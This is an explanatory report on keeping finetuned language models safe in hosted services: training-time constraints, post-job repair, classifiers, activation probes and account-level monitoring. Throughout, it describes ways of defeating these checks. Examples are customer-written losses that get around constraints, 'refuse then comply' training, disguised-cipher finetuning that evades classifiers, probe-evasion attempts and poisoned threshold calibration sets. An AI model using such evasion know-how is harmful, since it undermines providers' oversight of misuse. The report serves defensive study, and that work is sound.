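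Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{task}} = (1, -3)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 2)$. Their dot product is $1 - 6 = -5$, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 5, which gives

$$g' = (1, -3) - \frac{-5}{5}\,(1, 2) = (2, -1)$$

The dot product of $g'$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is $2 - 2 = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step would lower the task loss by about 0.10 and raise the safety loss by about 0.05. The projected step would leave the safety loss roughly unchanged but lower the task loss by only 0.05, half as much as the ordinary step.

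How much progress the customer loses depends on the angle between the gradients. A projected step keeps 99% of the progress if the cosine of that angle is −0.1, but only 19% if it is −0.9. A shop that wants a friendlier tone would probably lose little, while a company that trains a model to write attack code could lose most of its progress.

SafeGrad (2025) projects gradients in this way and uses the base model's own answers to define safe behaviour. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3 8B with 10% harmful data. The harmful score was 18.5%, compared with 27.6% for plain SFT, and accuracy was about the same, but a job took 1.47 hours instead of 0.19. The calculation above also holds only for small steps, so errors add up over hundreds of steps and the model can still become more harmful.

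### Why a constraint can fail

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) looked for ways around three common constraints. They first trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to those of the base model. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73% while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit on distance could restrict an honest customer's training before it stopped an attacker's.

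They then limited how far the model's internal representations could move. The harmful score rose from 12% to 59% while that distance hardly changed. In a third experiment, they fixed matrix $A$ of a rank-1 adapter at random values and trained only $B$. The model became harmful in every trial. This suggests that harmful learning doesn't need a few particular directions, because random restrictions would usually have blocked it if it did.

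These are worst cases, since Lu and colleagues designed the training to get around each constraint. A customer could do the same by writing the loss function for a low-level training API, but not by only uploading a file. The experiments also show that a provider can't treat a small change in the weights as evidence that a model is safe.

### Two newer constraints

Surgery uses a pattern in how language models distribute attention. An attention head is a part of the model that decides how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct much of their attention to one token, often the first, even if it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. For head $h$, let $\alpha_h$ be the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink, and let $d_h$ be its value on harmful answers minus its value on refusals. Surgery minimises

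$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max(0,\, d_h)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the customer's loss, $H$ is the set of all heads, $|H|$ is their number and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes each head towards giving the sink no more attention on harmful answers than on refusals.

The evidence that positive values of $d_h$ cause harm is weak. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of harmful data from none to half in one test, the number of heads with a positive value rose only from 553 to 580, out of about 1,000. They also report that switching off those heads made the model less harmful, but they state the opposite in one sentence, probably by mistake. The evidence that Surgery itself works is stronger. It reduced the harmful score on Llama 3 8B from 27.6% to 8.9%, and it also worked on two sets of harmful requests not used in its training.

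Safety Anchor constrains the model at its output. Just before a language model writes a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The model compares this list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most likely next tokens. An attacker can change the earlier layers in many ways, but to get a harmful opening it must change the final hidden state. The method works as follows:

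1. The provider chooses $K$ harmful questions, the anchors $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$.
2. Before the job, it runs each anchor through the base model and saves the final hidden state at the end of the question, $h_{\text{ref}}(x'_k)$.
3. For each batch of the customer's data, the training program calculates the ordinary loss $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$.
4. It also runs the anchors through the model in training to get the current states, $h_\theta(x'_k)$.
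5. It updates the weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x'_k)\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lu and colleagues used $\lambda = 50$ and eight anchors, which made training 7% slower. Even one anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6% on a sentiment task. They found that the final states for other harmful questions lay close to the anchor's, while those for harmless questions lay much further away. This may be why one question can protect against many.

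The harmful score was 5.8% with the penalty on the last of the 32 layers, but 55.9% with the same penalty on layer 30.

The penalty applies to the end of the question, so it directly controls only the first token of the answer. This matches the explanation that safety training mostly affects how answers begin. The limitation also suggests an attack in which a customer could train the model to open with a refusal and then answer the harmful question. The anchor penalty probably would not prevent this, and a provider should test for it before relying on the method.

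### Repairing the model after the job

A provider can also finetune the model normally and repair it afterward. Antidote (2025) removes weights linked to harmful answers, and DirectionAlign (2025) resets part of the finetuned model to the base model's values. Both need extra data to find which weights to change.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repair a model by training it on a single refusal. To choose the example, they start with 256 harmful questions paired with refusals. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model, $\theta^*$ the model after the customer's job, and $s$ a list of zeros and ones that marks which examples to use. The repaired model $\theta(s)$ is the result of SFT on the marked examples, starting from $\theta^*$. The best choice of $s$ minimises

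$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(s)}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(s)}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \lambda\lVert s\rVert^2$$

$D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful prompts, $D_{\text{task}}$ is a set of prompts from the customer's task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers to $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The first term pushes the repaired model to answer harmful prompts like the base model, and the second pushes it to answer the customer's prompts like the finetuned model. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, helps the search. If $s$ must mark exactly one example, this term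 is the same for every choice.

The selected example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, with a short refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues repaired the model by training it on this example for ten epochs. In their hardest mathematics test, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on school problems plus 100 harmful examples, and it then answered 93.6% of harmful prompts. After the repair it answered none, and its mathematics score stayed at 84.7%. The repair also worked when the model had been trained to give a harmful answer to the same security question, and when it had been trained to refuse first and then comply.

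The repair did not make every model completely safe. Harmfulness fell from 96.4% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 97.0% to 17.3% in Mistral 7B. Both ended below their levels before any finetuning, which were 12.1% and 23.6%, so the repair met Rosati and colleagues' stricter standard. If a provider starts with a poorly aligned base model, the repaired model will still be poorly aligned.

The choice of safety example matters. On a Llama 2 model, three general refusals brought the harmful rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more safety examples helped little and made the model worse at the customer's task.

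Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. The gradient from one general refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient from the whole safety set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that most of the gradient's strength lies in about 20 directions, but this is weaker evidence because the gradient from any short example occupies few directions. The result agrees with Guo and colleagues' earlier repair, which used ten safety examples.

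### Results against plain SFT

The table compares each method with plain SFT in the same study. It includes four methods not described above. ConstrainedSFT limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer. AsFT penalises updates that lead away from the direction in which safety training moved the weights. DSS scores parts of each answer for safety and reduces training on the harmful parts. SPARD alternates between training on the customer's task and steps that bring the model back into a safe region. The set-up column gives the base model, the task and the harmful share of the training data. Scores are percentages, except on the database task, where they measure how closely the words of the query match a reference.

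| Study | Set-up | Method | Accuracy: SFT → method | Harmful score: SFT → method | Added time | Added GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, maths, 20% | Booster (2025) | 10.9 → 16.3 | 23.9 → 9.1 | 4.09 h once | 10.7 GB once |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, maths, 20% | Antibody (2026) | 10.9 → 15.1 | 23.9 → 1.2 | 4.81 h once, 0.20 h per job | 10.9 GB once, 2.4 GB per job |
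| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | SafeGrad (2025) | 64.7 → 65.3 | 27.6 → 18.5 | 1.28 h | 31.5 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | ConstrainedSFT (2025) | 64.7 → 67.6 | 27.6 → 17.6 | 0.09 h | 16.9 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | AsFT (2025) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 27.6 → 16.1 | 0.50 h | 40.9 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | DSS (2025) | 64.7 → 57.1 | 27.6 → 16.8 | 0.08 h | 24.8 GB |
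| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | SPARD (2025) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 27.6 → 20.6 | 0.03 h | 1.0 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, maths, 10% | Surgery (2026) | 64.7 → 68.5 | 27.6 → 8.9 | 0.05 h | 5.1 GB |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, maths, 10% | Booster (2025) | 82.8 → 76.2 | 71.1 → 71.5 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, maths, 10% | Safety Anchor (2026) | 82.8 → 82.6 | 71.1 → 5.6 | 7% | – |
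| Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, database queries, none | Antidote (2025) | 99.4 → 92.5 | 15.4 → 10.8 | 0.04 h | – |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, database queries, none | DirectionAlign (2025) | 99.4 → 96.8 | 15.4 → 2.1 | 1.33 h | – |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, database queries, none | DSS (2025) | 99.4 → 99.0 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 2.45 h | – |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, database queries, none | One-example repair (2026) | 99.4 → 99.4 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 0.02 h | – |
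| Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, maths, 100 examples | One-example repair (2026) | 84.7 → 84.7 | 93.6 → 0.0 | – | – |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | GPT-4.1, database queries, none | One-example repair (2026) | 100.0 → 99.8 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 0.01 h | – |

The 2026 methods lower accuracy very little in these tests, and some appear to raise it, though part of that gain may be chance. In Liu and colleagues' study, the accuracy of plain SFT varied between 63.4% and 68.2% as they changed the amount of training data, with no clear trend. That 4.8-point range is larger than Surgery's gain of 3.8 points. On news classification, Surgery lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, close to the two-point loss that can make finetuning not worth doing. For Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics, the paper gives Surgery's accuracy as 89.7% in one place and 90.8% in another, compared with 90.7% for plain SFT, so it's unclear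 whether Surgery lowers accuracy by a point there.

Antibody adds only 0.20 hours per job, but that makes a 0.26-hour job 77% longer. Nguyen and colleagues call this overhead minimal, though few providers would agree across thousands of jobs. They also argue that Antibody's longer safety training only has to be done once, which is a fair point. Surgery adds 0.05 hours per job, an increase of 26%.

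The one-example repair took about 72 seconds on Llama 2. The small job in the cost example above trains in two and a half minutes, so the repair would add almost half to its training time. Ten steps on a single short example need very little computation, so loading the model probably takes up much of the 72 seconds. A provider could save most of that time by repairing the model before unloading it.

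### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

Booster's harmful score on school mathematics is 9.1% in one study and 71.5% in another. DSS reduced the harmful score to zero in one study but left it at 16.8% in another, where it also lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Even plain SFT's harmful score ranges from 23.9% to 71.1%, and the higher figure comes from the study with the smaller share of harmful data.

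The studies' different training settings may matter as much as their different base models. Nguyen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both trained adapters for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001. The constant that multiplies $BA$ in an adapter is usually a chosen number divided by the rank. Nguyen and colleagues used 4 divided by a rank of 32, or 0.125, while Lu and colleagues used 16 divided by a rank of 16, or 1. The same learning rate can therefore change the model about eight times as fast in Lu and colleagues' tests.

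That could explain much of Booster's failure there. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate in their own tests, Booster's harmful score climbed quickly, while Antibody's score began to rise significantly only at ten times the usual rate. Lu and colleagues did not test Antibody, but by this rough calculation their settings would be close to the point where it starts to weaken.

Time measurements differ too. Nguyen and colleagues measured no extra time for Lisa, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it more than doubled job time. Each group also tested its own method against other people's, and researchers usually know best how to tune the method they invented. An independent test with the same models, data and settings would therefore be more informative than any of these comparisons.

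A simple combination of older methods is also worth including in such a test. When Nguyen and colleagues hardened models with Booster and then trained them with Lisa, the average harmful score over three tasks was 1.8% on Llama 2 and 2.7% on Gemma 2, compared with 1.3% and 4.7% for Antibody. They acknowledge that the combination may be more robust in some cases.

### Models, tasks and harmful data

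Most of these experiments use open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The main exception is GPT-4.1. Finetuning it on harmless database queries raised its harmful rate from zero to 12.4%, and the model evidently still passed OpenAI's checks. Zhang, He and colleagues then repaired it with a second hosted job, using ten examples, the minimum OpenAI allows. This is the closest test to real hosted finetuning, but it covers only one task. The reported 0.01 GPU hours is probably an estimate, because outsiders can't see how many OpenAI used.

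The tasks are mostly sentiment, news topics, school mathematics, database queries and summaries of conversations. They don't look much like harmful requests, so a defence can more easily tell the two apart. Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general questions and instructions. Its harmful score there was 24.2%, and its rate of preferred answers fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. That fall may be chance, because the test had only 105 questions and the standard error of the difference is almost seven points. The harmful score is more concerning, because many customers finetune models for open conversation.

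Safety Anchor kept the harmful score at 6.2% on AlpacaEval. But even that test doesn't include data from moderators, hospitals or security companies, which the defence could mistake for an attack. The one-example repair could harm an approved security customer. It is meant to make the model treat dangerous prompts as the base model did, so it could restore the refusals that the provider had agreed to remove.

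The provider also needs its own harmful data, and the amount varies by method. Antibody used 4,972 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. With only 1,000 prompts, its harmful score on mathematics rose from 1.2% to 8.4%. Safety Anchor needs only a few questions and no harmful answers, so it is easier to set up and its data is safer to store.

Most of these studies take their defence, attack and test data from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, or from sets derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used overlapping examples for the three purposes, so they built separate sets. Even separate examples from one collection test only part of generalisation, because an attacker might train on a kind of harm that the collection barely covers. Surgery's harmful score was 8.9% on BeaverTails and 13.0% on SORRY-Bench,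 so some protection carried over. All these scores are based on responses to dangerous requests, so they would not detect emergent misalignment.

### Tuning and long training runs

A provider can't practically tune the settings for every job. Safety Anchor appears fairly insensitive to its penalty strength. On the sentiment task, strengths of 50 and 100 both kept the harmful score below 8%, with accuracy within a point of plain SFT. Surgery is more sensitive to its setting $\lambda$ on some models. On Qwen2.5 14B, raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 increased the harmful score from 11.3% to 22.2% and cut accuracy by about four points.

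The customer's own settings can cause larger problems. When Liu and colleagues used a tenth of their normal learning rate, Surgery's harmful score was only 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for plain SFT. The model was safe largely because it had learned so little. At ten times the normal rate, Surgery's harmful score rose to 23.3% and its accuracy fell sharply, as did that of most other methods. A provider could limit the learning rate, but different tasks need different values.

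Some defences also weaken over long finetuning runs. In Lu and colleagues' tests, several older defences exceeded a harmful score of 30% within ten epochs, while Safety Anchor stayed below that level for 50. Nguyen and colleagues found that Antibody's score stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs, though they used gentler adapter settings. Rosati and colleagues recommended testing with at least 10,000 harmful examples. Most of the attacks described here used 300 or fewer, and the largest attack tested against the one-example repair used 1,000. The lack of larger tests matters less for a hosted service, since a data check should catch a file with 10,000 harmful examples.

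### Adapters, graders and customer-written training

Antibody and Safety Anchor have been tested with adapters, which many hosted services use. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights in every Surgery experiment. If Surgery only works that way, serving a separate copy of the full model for each customer would cost far more than the extra three minutes of training. Surgery's penalty could in principle work with an adapter, but this would need to be tested.

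There is much less evidence on reinforcement finetuning (RFT), because the experiments above all train on example answers. In RFT, a grader that rewards harmful answers can make the model less safe even when the training file contains no harmful answers. Liu and colleagues list one attack of this kind, HarmRLVR, and a proposed defence in which the provider trains the model in advance to neutralise harmful rewards.

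Safety Anchor's penalty and the one-example repair might transfer to RFT, because neither depends on the customer's answers. Antibody's weights would need a new design, because Antibody computes them by comparing a refusal with an answer from the customer's file. RFT also reinforces whatever raises the score, including ways around a penalty, so good results with SFT are weak evidence that a method will work with RFT.

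Low-level training APIs further limit the choice of methods. A customer who writes the loss function can leave out the provider's penalty, unless the provider adds it on its own machines after the customer's program sends its instructions. Hardening the base model still works, but it only delays the loss of safety. Repairing the model works if the provider keeps the weights and does the repair after the last training step. If the customer can download the model before the repair, or train it again afterwards, the provider has to rely on hardening alone.

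## Safeguards while the finetuned model is in use

Some harmful models will get past tests and training safeguards. A provider that keeps the weights can still catch them in use, because every request and answer passes through its machines. It can refuse a request, stop an answer halfway, or inspect the model's activations as it generates text. It can also block a single end user, withdraw the finetuned model, or suspend the customer's account. When many customers share one base model, the provider can withdraw a finetuned model by no longer loading its adapter, which leaves the other customers unaffected.

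If the provider discovers a new kind of misuse after release, it can update one monitor to protect every model that customers have already trained, without retraining any of them.

### A separate classifier

One kind of monitor is a second model that reads requests and answers and scores them for harm. Anthropic calls its versions Constitutional Classifiers, because it generates their training examples from a written "constitution" of what Claude may and may not help with. College chemistry homework is fine, for instance, but making chemical weapons is not. Such a monitor works as follows:

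1. The provider writes the rules, generates harmless and harmful conversations from them, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.
2. It runs the classifier on ordinary conversations and chooses a threshold that flags only a small share of them, such as 0.1%.
3. When a request arrives, the classifier scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the provider refuses the request.
4. While the finetuned model writes its answer, the classifier reads the new tokens in small batches, together with the request.
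5. If the score crosses the threshold, the provider stops the answer.

Step 4 uses both the request and the answer because some answers look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with an older one that checked requests and answers separately. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new design, but it took 50% more computation.

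*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that including harmless examples of permitted topics in the training data made its classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because they could then be stricter without refusing more ordinary questions. In early trials, adding topics that a previous version had refused too often also reduced false alarms. A provider serving a hospital could likewise add clinical notes about overdoses to the harmless examples.

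This classifier is a separate model, so a customer's finetuning job doesn't change it. But a customer can train a model to exchange harmful content in disguised form, and a classifier that sees only the text may not detect it.

### A probe on the model's activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The simplest kind calculates

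$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, from one layer or several, $w$ is an equally long list of learned weights, and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the raw score $z_t$ into a probability $p_t$. The provider builds and uses the probe in these steps:

1. It runs conversations that it has already labelled harmful or harmless through the model and saves the activations.
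2. It adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful conversations get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The language model itself stays the same.
3. When the model is in use, the server calculates $z_t$ at every token.
4. It smooths the scores with a running average, $s_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.
5. If $s_t$ crosses a threshold, the server stops the answer or sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier.

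The smoothing keeps a single high-scoring token from blocking an answer. If the running average is −2 and the next token scores 4, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the average rises only to −1.4. Several such tokens in a row would take it above zero.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

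Providers can use a probe to decide which exchanges need further checks. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 55% of the probe's raw score plus 45% of the classifier's.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that allows requests with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which could be a problem for customers who send whole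 contracts. Attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded.

### Wrongly blocked requests and added computation

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the company's 2025 and 2026 systems. The 2025 system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic puts the refusal rate of the 2026 system at 0.05% and the added computation at about 1%.

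Cunningham and colleagues also measured the steps in between. The table gives computation relative to their version of the older design.

| System | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

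The large improvement is in computation. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the updated version of the older design, and two of the systems that used more computation refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. This figure counts every flagged request, including any that were harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be slightly lower.

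Anthropic ran these tests on its own Claude models and reports no tests on models that customers had finetuned. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, while many customers finetune small ones. If a classifier is as large as the model it protects, running it on all the traffic roughly doubles the computation, and running it on 5.5% of the traffic adds roughly 5.5%.

Even a very low false-alarm rate affects many people. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% gives

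$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 5{,}000$$

wrongly blocked answers a day. At 0.38%, it would be 38,000. If an employee spent one minute on each of the 5,000, reviewing a single day's false alarms would take 83 hours.

### Do probes work on finetuned models?

Youstra and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They finetuned Llama 3.1 70B many times, on harmless tasks and on data that taught it to answer harmful requests in disguised form. They then trained one probe on the activations of eight of these models, four harmless and four harmful, and tested it on those models and on others not used to train it.

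The table compares the probe with three alternatives. Detection is the share of harmful requests caught, averaged across seven kinds of disguise. The last column shows the lowest accuracy on any of the harmless finetuning tasks.

| Monitor | Average detection | Lowest detection | Lowest accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.03% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Another language model, told to look for disguised requests | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% |
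| The finetuned model, asked to judge the request itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The probe worked well on finetuned models it had not been trained on. It detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful requests on three new kinds of disguise, and was right at least 99.6% of the time on new harmless tasks. A probe trained only on undisguised text did much worse, but adding a single family of disguises to its training helped a great deal.

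Youstra and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate only as "low to moderate" and show it in graphs. The 99.6% accuracy suggests a low rate but doesn't measure it directly, because the tests on harmless models also included harmful requests. If the rate were 0.4%, the service with 10 million daily requests would wrongly block 40,000 of them each day.

The probe may also have learned to detect the disguise rather than the harm. The harmful models were tested only on harmful requests, so the test could not show whether the probe would also flag harmless requests in disguised form. A provider might not mind, since few honest customers would need such a disguise, but the result is weaker evidence that the probe would detect harmful requests in plain language. Youstra and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew about the probe. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) tested whether a finetuned Claude Haiku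 4.5 could be trained to evade probes, and none of three attempts reduced the probe's AUC below 0.97. AUC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one.

### Each adapter shifts the activations

A probe is trained on one model's activations, and each customer's adapter changes those activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and then finetuned the models with adapters. The probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in almost 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe degraded little.

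These results look worse than those of Youstra and colleagues, but Duan's probes were not trained on any finetuned models. Training on several finetuned models probably makes a probe rely on patterns that survive finetuning. The information a probe needs also usually remains in the model after finetuning. New probes that Duan trained on the finetuned models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

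Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through both models and calculates a correction that maps the finetuned model's activations back to the base model's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

However, a threshold can become unsuitable even when the AUC stays high. If finetuning raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of requests and therefore the AUC stay the same, but many more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose to 15.12% while the AUC changed by less than 0.006. In another case, false alarms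 almost disappeared, but detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Most of these updates were public releases rather than customers' adapters, and the worst case was training a raw text model to follow instructions. Customers' finetuning jobs usually change a model less. Four later training steps in the same study changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. But a provider can't know in advance which adapters will cause problems, so it has to measure each one.

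### Setting a threshold for each adapter

The simplest remedy is to run stored harmless prompts through the finetuned model and choose a new threshold from the scores. In Shire and Kim's tests with 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, often left the rate far from its target even when the AUC was good.

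At a 1% threshold, about ten of the 1,000 prompts score above the threshold. The provider would need 20,000 prompts to have ten above a 0.05% threshold. At 200 tokens each, that is 4 million tokens, which takes over three times as much computation as training the small 600,000-token job in the earlier cost example. If the probe only decides which 5% of exchanges go to a second classifier, 200 prompts are enough, and the computation is about 3% of the training. So for small jobs, it makes sense to let the probe select exchanges and leave the final decision to a text classifier, which the adapter doesn't affect.

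The provider should check the probe's detection rate as well as its false alarm rate, because Shire and Kim found that an attacker who controls an update can hide one category of harm from the probe without setting off checks on AUC or false alarms. Customers have less control than that attacker if they upload only data, and more if they write the training loop. The provider can measure detection with almost no extra work by recording the probe's scores while it tests the finished model on harmful prompts.

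### Different customers and the same monitor

A threshold that suits general traffic may block too many of a hospital's legitimate requests. Suppose that hospitals, security firms and content moderators send 1% of the 10 million daily requests but account for half of the 5,000 false alarms. The provider would then wrongly block 2,500 of their 100,000 requests, or 2.5%. A model that is right 95% of the time when it answers would correctly answer only 92.6% of their requests.

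The provider could set each threshold with the customer's own harmless prompts instead of general ones. Shire and Kim cite another study in which resetting a threshold worked only with prompts from the population for which the provider had validated it. But a dishonest customer could slip harmful prompts into the set. The threshold depends on the highest scores, so a few harmful prompts can raise it a lot. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

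This also suggests a safeguard that takes fairly little work. The provider needs to read only the ten or so highest-scoring prompts out of the 1,000. A hospital might agree to that more readily than to a review of its whole training file.

The delay also varies between customers. If a second check takes 0.4 seconds and 5.5% of requests need it, the average delay is 22 milliseconds. For a security company that has half its requests checked twice, the average is 200 milliseconds, and each of those requests waits the full 0.4 seconds. A provider can avoid the wait by checking answers after sending them, but then it can't take back a harmful answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new processor design, OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a slower monitor that reasons about content, after answers are sent, and uses faster classifiers to select which content it checks.

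### Signals across an account

A late check can still help the provider decide what to do about the account. Evidence from many requests is also much stronger than evidence from one. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate $f$ and an end user sends $n$ harmless requests, the chance of at least $k$ false alarms is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}f^j(1-f)^{n-j}$$

if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 200 harmless requests has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. A monitor that catches just half of harmful requests would flag someone who sends 20 of them at least three times in more than 99.9% of cases.

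Real errors are not independent, though. If a poison centre finetunes a model for its staff, they will ask about toxic doses all day, and a monitor that wrongly flags one such question will probably flag many. The provider should therefore compare an account's flags with those it expects from the customer's approved use, and look for changes. Ten flags in a day may be normal for the poison centre but alarming for a shop.

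If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns errors and emails it a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

Customers can attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can act against one person without punishing the whole organisation. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each end user, such as a scrambled form of their email address, so OpenAI doesn't need to know who the person is. If someone seems suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer until extra checks finish. In clear cases it blocks the identifier. It currently has no way to unblock one, so a mistaken block is serious.

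Identifiers are recommended but optional, and a blocked person can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it. OpenAI currently says it may block people in this way for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, but it does not say whether this applies to finetuned models.

In hosted finetuning, the provider also has evidence from before deployment. A training file that barely passed, a model that did poorly on one category of the safety test and a cluster of flagged requests on the same subject may each be innocent, but together they justify a closer look. Combining this evidence only partly makes up for the limits that Davies and colleagues found in checks on single examples or requests, because the provider may have no flags to count if no single request looks harmful.

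The provider's response to flagged content should depend on the likely cause. If several unrelated end users get harmful answers from one model, its training data may be at fault, and the provider can withdraw the model and help the customer repair it. If the flags come from one end user, blocking that person is enough. Suspending the customer's account cuts off all their models and everyone who relies on them, so it makes sense only when the customer seems responsible or ignores repeated warnings.

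### When the customer takes the weights

All these safeguards end when a customer downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere, because the provider no longer sees the requests, answers or activations. The provider can close the customer's account, but the downloaded model will keep working.

An honest customer can run its own monitors. The provider could help by supplying a probe and a suitable threshold with the adapter, since a probe is a tiny file compared with the model. But the customer, or a thief who copies the weights, can switch the probe off.

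The risk of letting customers download finetuned weights depends on the base model. Refusing to return an adapter for a public model prevents little misuse, but releasing the full weights of a closed model would give an attacker something unavailable elsewhere.

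## Who can finetune, and for how long

A customer that leaves its finetuned model with the provider keeps the provider's safeguards, but can use the model only as long as the provider serves it. Continuity of service means that the customer can retrain when its data changes, keep serving the result, and move to a new base model before the old one disappears. It differs from uptime, the share of the time that a service works, because a service can have excellent uptime and still close. In September 2025, heavy demand slowed OpenAI's finetuning jobs for nearly a day, according to OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025). That was an uptime problem, and customers only had to wait.

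### OpenAI's closure by date

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding down self-serve finetuning, in which customers start jobs themselves. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retirements, and from later changes to that list.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a finetuning job cannot start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a finetuned model in the past 60 days cannot start a job either |
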